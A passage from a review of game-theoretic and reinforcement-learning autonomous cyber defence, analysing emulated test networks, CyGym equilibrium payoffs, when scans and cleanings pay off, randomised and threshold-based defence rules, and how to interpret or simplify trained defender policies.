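| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
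| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

The attacker is three times as likely as a client to trigger a medium-priority alert before the change, and a third as likely afterwards. A fixed rule that blocks medium-priority traffic is therefore useful at first but becomes counterproductive.

Snort blocked few clients when set to act on high-priority alerts and blocked much of the attack when set to act on medium-priority alerts. COL was among the best on both measures and adapted after the change, which is a clear advantage over a fixed rule. However, the attacker never adapted, so the result is not evidence about equilibrium play. COL's list also contained exactly the two alert distributions in the table, so the emulated test shows that the defender can recognise a change it has prepared for, but does not show that it can cope with a change missing from its list.

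### Training inside an emulated network

Most researchers train agents in a simulator because emulations run slowly. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) does the same, then connects the trained defender to a network of virtual machines. A program translates network events into the form the defender learned from, and translates the defender's choices into commands. The researchers had built only one such network and reserved it to test whether the defender copes with a network it has not trained on.

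*FOE-Dreamer* (November 2026) trains its defender directly on an emulated network with real vulnerabilities and simulated users. This avoids the errors that arise when a defender moves from a simulator to real software, but each action takes longer.

In both cases, the quality of the simulated users matters. According to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), a defender that trains without ordinary users may learn to stop attacks in ways that seriously disrupt normal traffic. The any-alert rule in the stopping game has this fault, which was visible only because the game included simulated clients.

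### What organisations use

Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Automated responses still come from the fixed playbooks described earlier. One obstacle is that a defender can't safely learn by trial and error during live intrusions. Companies may keep their defences secret, however, so there could be examples that haven't been made public.

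The newest experiments still do not use production networks. *FOE-Dreamer* calls its test environment an "operational network", but explains that this means an emulated network without real attackers or users.

Military research has moved towards demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, which summarises a British defence programme, reports that autonomous defence is feasible on "real" representative networks. Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (February 2025) described the programme's goal as a concept demonstrator that could respond to attacks in a military setting, and said that several of its concepts were ready to support human defenders. Frazer-Nash is the contractor leading the development work, so it is assessing its own programme. Neither document describes routine use of autonomous defence.

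Operators could also use a learned strategy for advice before letting it control anything. Hammar and Stadler suggest that their stopping strategies could determine when an existing security system alerts a human operator. A mistimed alert would waste the operator's time but wouldn't disconnect any clients.

### The record in physical security

Game-theoretic defences have been used for longer outside computing. Examples include the Stackelberg systems for Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals, mentioned earlier, and PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began using in 2011 to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. These deployments show that organisations are willing to base their daily work on a computed mixed strategy.

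However, they calculate their schedules with optimisation methods, so they are not evidence for reinforcement learning. An airport has a modest number of terminals and roads to protect, so its planners can list the targets and estimate their values. An enterprise defender must choose among far more combinations of actions, and the list of vulnerable machines may change every day.

The timing of decisions also differs. A patrol schedule allocates guards before an attack, and a supervisor can check it in advance. An automated intrusion response system acts during a suspected attack, often within seconds. Unlike a patrol planner, it has to estimate from noisy alerts whether an attacker is already inside, and a false alarm can interrupt a working service.

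Adoption is also weak evidence of how many attacks a schedule prevents. Terrorist attacks on airports and ports are rare, so even several years without one may not distinguish a good schedule from a mediocre one. Computer networks are attacked far more often, so a field trial on one would be more informative, if an organisation were willing to run it.

Like the road games, the evidence from physical security applies best to decisions that a network defender can make in advance, such as where to place honeypots, which machines to audit and when to run scans. A person can review the plan before using it.

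## What the computed equilibria tell a defender to do

The most detailed advice comes from CyGym, where the equilibrium defender scans less as work becomes more valuable, as the penalty for defending rises and as the network grows. Some of this advice would hold in many games, but much of it depends on how many points the simulator assigns to each action.

### How the CyGym defence changes with its settings

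Lanier and Vorobeychik varied one feature of the game at a time and computed a new equilibrium for each value. In one test, the defender earned 0.1, 1 or 10 points for each completed job. When jobs were worth more, the defender's total payoff rose, but the defender scanned less often. Lanier and Vorobeychik explain the drop in scanning by arguing that defensive actions interrupt work, which loses the defender more points when each job is worth more.

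Raising the cost of defence had a similar effect. The defender acted less, and its machines completed more work. In extreme cases, the defender stopped acting altogether.

Scanning less doesn't necessarily lead to more compromised machines, because a scan only provides information and the defender can clean a machine without one. But a defender that stops acting entirely never removes the attacker from any machine, so the compromise rate should rise.

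On larger networks, the attacker held more machines at each step and the defender scanned less. Both players' payoffs fell. Lanier and Vorobeychik attribute the attacker's lower payoff to the time it spends searching for a domain controller. They attribute the drop in scanning to diminishing returns, since each scan covers a smaller share of a larger network.

The payoff table doesn't fully support that explanation. The penalty for a scan is 0.50 per machine, so scanning twice as many machines should incur twice the penalty. The plotted results are also per machine, so a defender that ran the same number of scans on a network twice the size would appear to scan half as often. The drop in the defender's payoff is more convincing, because dividing a fixed loss among more machines would make it look smaller.

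The zero-day tests used ten machines, each with up to three exploitable applications. In tests where the number of flaws was fixed, there were ten, so each exploit would match five flaws on average when two exploits were possible, but only one when ten were possible. When the number of flaws grew with the number of possible exploits, the defender's payoff fell even though the defender took more defensive actions.

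These results suggest that a defender benefits when no single flaw affects many machines. But this benefit follows from how the tests distribute the flaws, and would probably hold for most defences, whether or not they came from an equilibrium.

### When a scan is worth its cost

Cleaning a compromised machine earns 0.30 points, so finding an intruder with a scan and then cleaning the machine still loses 0.20 points overall, unless the cleaning prevents later damage. The defender can instead clean without scanning, which loses only 0.01 points if the machine is healthy.

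A scan is useful only if it improves a later decision, such as whether to clean. Suppose the scan is always right and the attacker holds the machine with probability p. Let G be the net gain from cleaning a compromised machine and L the loss from cleaning a healthy one. Without a scan, the defender earns pG − (1 − p)L by cleaning, or 0 by leaving the machine alone. With a scan, it cleans only when necessary and earns pG. If G is positive, the scan is therefore worth

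min[pG, (1 − p)L]

and stops being worthwhile once it costs more than this. At the start of a CyGym episode, the attacker holds 40% of the machines. With G = 0.30 and L = 0.01, a scan is then worth 0.006 points, about one eightieth of its cost. Making intrusions more damaging would not change this, because a scan can never be worth more than L. Even if one scan prevented a needless cleaning at each of an episode's 30 steps, it would save only 0.30 points.

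Cleaning keeps a machine busy, so the lost work makes scanning more attractive. If cleaning interrupts two jobs, each worth v, and removing an intruder prevents 5 points of later damage, then L = 0.01 + 2v and G = 5.30 − 2v. The table again uses p = 0.4.

| Value of a job | L | G | Highest worthwhile cost of a scan | Best choice if a scan costs 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 5.10 | 0.13 | Clean without scanning |
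| 1 | 2.01 | 3.30 | 1.21 | Scan, then clean if necessary |
| 10 | 20.01 | −14.70 | 0 | Do nothing |

In this example, scanning is worthwhile only when work has a moderate value. If work has little value, the defender might as well clean every machine without scanning first, and if work is very valuable, the defender should leave even a compromised machine running. Raising the value of work from low to moderate can therefore lead to more scans.

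These limits are generous because a real scan makes mistakes. CyGym's defender can also take only one type of action per step, so a scan delays any cleaning. If the scan interrupted one job worth 1 point, it would lose the defender 1.50 points in total and would no longer be worthwhile in the middle row.

Given this calculation, it is also unclear why the CyGym defender scans at all when work is worth little. Scans may help it choose between actions with larger penalties, such as restoring the network. Training may also have stopped before the defender learned a better policy.

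The decision to clean is much less sensitive to the listed penalty. At p = 0.4, and ignoring lost work, cleaning remains worthwhile until the penalty for a needless cleaning reaches 0.20, 20 times the listed figure. Giving up cleaning therefore makes sense only if the penalty is far higher than listed or cleaning causes a substantial loss of work.

### What would hold under other payoffs

If the attacker's strategy stays the same, raising the cost of a scan never makes an optimally responding defender scan more on average. Suppose one policy is best when a scan costs c₁ and uses n₁ scans on average, and another is best at a higher cost c₂ and uses n₂. Let D be how much more the second policy earns before scan costs are subtracted. D is at most c₁(n₂ − n₁) because the first policy is best at c₁, and at least c₂(n₂ − n₁) because the second is best at c₂. Since c₂ is larger than c₁, both bounds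 can hold only if n₂ is no larger than n₁.

The same argument shows that the defender never completes less work when work becomes more valuable. It doesn't show that the defender scans less. Whether it does depends on how much scans and repairs interfere with work.

An attacker that adapts can change the result. Suppose an attack earns the attacker 1 point if the defender doesn't scan and loses it 3 if the defender does. The defender loses 10 from an attack it misses, and c for each scan. In equilibrium:

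- The defender scans with probability 1/4, which makes attacking and waiting equally good for the attacker.
- The attacker attacks with probability c/10, which makes scanning and not scanning equally good for the defender.

If the cost of a scan doubles from 0.50 to 1, the defender still scans a quarter of the time, but the attack rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Further increases also lead to more attacks without changing the scan rate, until a scan costs more than 10 and the defender stops scanning.

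The attacker's payoffs matter just as much. If the defender's losses stay the same but the game is zero-sum, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses and doesn't mind being caught, so it has no reason to wait. The defender should then scan every time, as long as a scan costs less than 10. Lanier and Vorobeychik define their game for larger networks as zero-sum, so its equilibria could imply a different defense from CyGym's even on the same network.

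An organisation whose payoffs differ slightly from the model's may still lose little by following the computed strategy. If the attacker follows the computed equilibrium, the payoff-error bounds of Lanier and colleagues, explained earlier, limit this loss even when the errors come from a wrong model.

Small errors per job can add up, though. Ten machines that each finish one job per step complete 300 jobs in a 30-step episode. Misjudging the value of each job by 0.1 could then shift a payoff by 30 points, more than the 23.7 points by which CyGym's equilibrium defence outscored doing nothing in the standard version.

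### Three common pieces of advice

#### Randomise

The checkpoint and three-route games support randomising, because the defender can't cover every route and the attacker can learn a fixed pattern. The 2020 experiments by Hammar and Stadler also support this, because self-play produced random policies and training against a script mostly did not. Both kinds of training included the same small bonus for randomness, so the bonus can't explain the difference by itself.

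The random policies were still selective. Hammar and Stadler found that these policies combined identifying threats with forecasting the next attack. Choosing at random among all available actions is a different strategy, and it did worse than the equilibrium defence in CyGym.

Randomising does not help against an attacker that never adapts, or one that can see the defender's choice before acting. It is also unnecessary when the defender can divide its effort finely, as with the login delays in the layered-defence game.

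#### Make the attacker's good options equally attractive

This advice comes from games like the three-route example, where the defender has limited coverage and one side's gain is the other's loss. To hold the attacker's expected gain to t, the defender guards each route worth v > t with probability 1 − t/v and leaves the other routes unguarded.

Without solving the game, an operator can roughly check a defence by asking several experienced testers which route they would attack. If they all prefer the same route, it probably needs more protection. The check is only as good as the testers' knowledge of the network and of what a real attacker wants.

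The advice can fail when the two sides value targets differently. In the three-target example from Korzhyk and colleagues, making the targets equally attractive minimised the attacker's gain, but a different allocation guaranteed the defender more. The advice also fails when attackers can't switch targets. Suppose a website can run on either of two databases, a successful attack on either does the same damage, and most intruders can exploit only the first. The defender should then always run the second instead of switching between them.

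#### Act on suspicion instead of a schedule

The stopping game of Hammar and Stadler, described in the previous section, supports acting once the probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold. The right threshold depends on the payoffs. In the cleaning example above, it is

L / (G + L)

which is 4% when a job is worth 0.1 and 38% when it is worth 1. When a job is worth 10, cleaning is never worthwhile. An organisation can therefore adopt the form of the rule from a published game, but it needs its own figures to set the threshold.

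A threshold rule is better than a schedule only if the alerts contain useful information. Suppose an intrusion begins with probability 2% each day, alerts reveal nothing, and the defender cleans the machine when the probability of an intrusion reaches 30%. The defender will then clean it every 18 days, a fixed schedule that an attacker can learn. Varying the threshold at random, as Hammar and Stadler's method does, makes the timing harder to predict.

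The rule also relies on a correct estimate of how often intrusions begin. If the true rate in this example is 5% a day, the probability of an intrusion after 18 days is 60%, twice what the defender believes. The rule can fail, too, if an intruder suppresses the alerts.

### Using a mixture of neural policies

An equilibrium from PSRO is a list of neural networks with a probability for each. A program can easily use it by drawing one network at the start of an episode and following it to the end. Redrawing at every step would produce a different strategy.

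Suppose an attacker has an exploit for a company's VPN but not for its remote desktop service. One defence policy always protects the VPN, the other always protects remote desktop, and the equilibrium chooses each with probability 50%. If the defender chooses a policy once and keeps it, the attacker gets in with probability 50%. If the defender chooses again at each of ten steps and the attacker tries every time, the attacker gets in with probability 99.9%, because the VPN only has to be unprotected once. Counting how often the defender protects each service wouldn't reveal the difference, because the average is half the time in both cases.

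A working network has no episodes, so the operator must also decide when to redraw the policy. Redrawing too often can create gaps like the one above, but keeping the same policy for months gives an intruder time to recognise it.

#### Reading behaviour from trained agents

Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, examined two open-source defenders from the CAGE 2 competition. They simplified the simulator's many states and actions, then counted the actions, timed the intrusions and recorded how each action changed the state of a machine. They could then see which actions worked and which were wasted, something they couldn't learn from a total score.

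A defender can be right to take an action that changes nothing. Under CyGym's listed payoffs, ignoring lost work, a defender that cleans machines with a 5% chance of being compromised will find nothing 95% of the time but still gain on average. To judge an action, an analyst has to know what the defender could observe when it acted.

The two defenders faced scripted attackers, so their behaviour isn't an example of equilibrium play. Kiely and colleagues found that CAGE 2 defenders' strategies vary with the attacker, so a description of how a defender plays against one attacker may not apply to another.

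Newer tools aim to make this kind of analysis easier. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) proposes a framework for explaining trained cyber agents that doesn't depend on a particular agent or simulator. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents an interactive display of how agents perform. Such tools can help an operator notice strange behaviour, but the operator needs a separate test to find out whether an attacker could exploit it.

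Testing more situations doesn't remove the problem entirely. Lanier and colleagues prove that for any policy and any fixed set of test situations, another policy can act identically in all of them yet earn an arbitrarily different payoff. The proof assumes that a policy can behave in any way outside the tests, which is realistic for large neural networks when the computer network has far more states than tests. A policy could act sensibly in a thousand sampled situations and fail in one that an attacker knows how to create.

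### Can a simple rule replace the equilibrium?

Many operators would rather have a short rule than a set of neural networks. In the three-route game, the die-rolling rule described earlier keeps 89% of the equilibrium's improvement over a fixed sensor in the worst case.

A rule that always makes the equilibrium's most common choice loses the equilibrium's protection against an attacker who learns the rule. The equilibrium guards the first route 62.5% of the time, so a rule that always guards it makes the same choice in most games. But an attacker who learns the rule takes the second route and gains 6. A decision tree built to predict a trained defender's most likely action could have the same flaw, and high prediction accuracy would hide it.

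In the stopping game, a person could read and check the set of seven thresholds in a single best response. But the equilibrium strategy mixes many such sets, and Hammar and Stadler did not test how much value a single set would lose against an attacker trained to exploit it.

Two defences with similar average scores can differ greatly in how much an attacker can gain against them. In the moving-target game, the best hand-written rule seemed to protect the defender about as well as the learned equilibrium, but a newly trained attacker gained about 19 points more against the rule than any attacker did against the equilibrium.

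None of the network studies described here extracted a simple rule from a trained equilibrium and then trained a new attacker against it. To test such a rule, researchers would freeze it and the original mixture, train new attackers against each with the same computing budget, and compare the defender's worst results. Adding a good hand-written rule to the comparison would also show whether the operator needed to compute the equilibrium.
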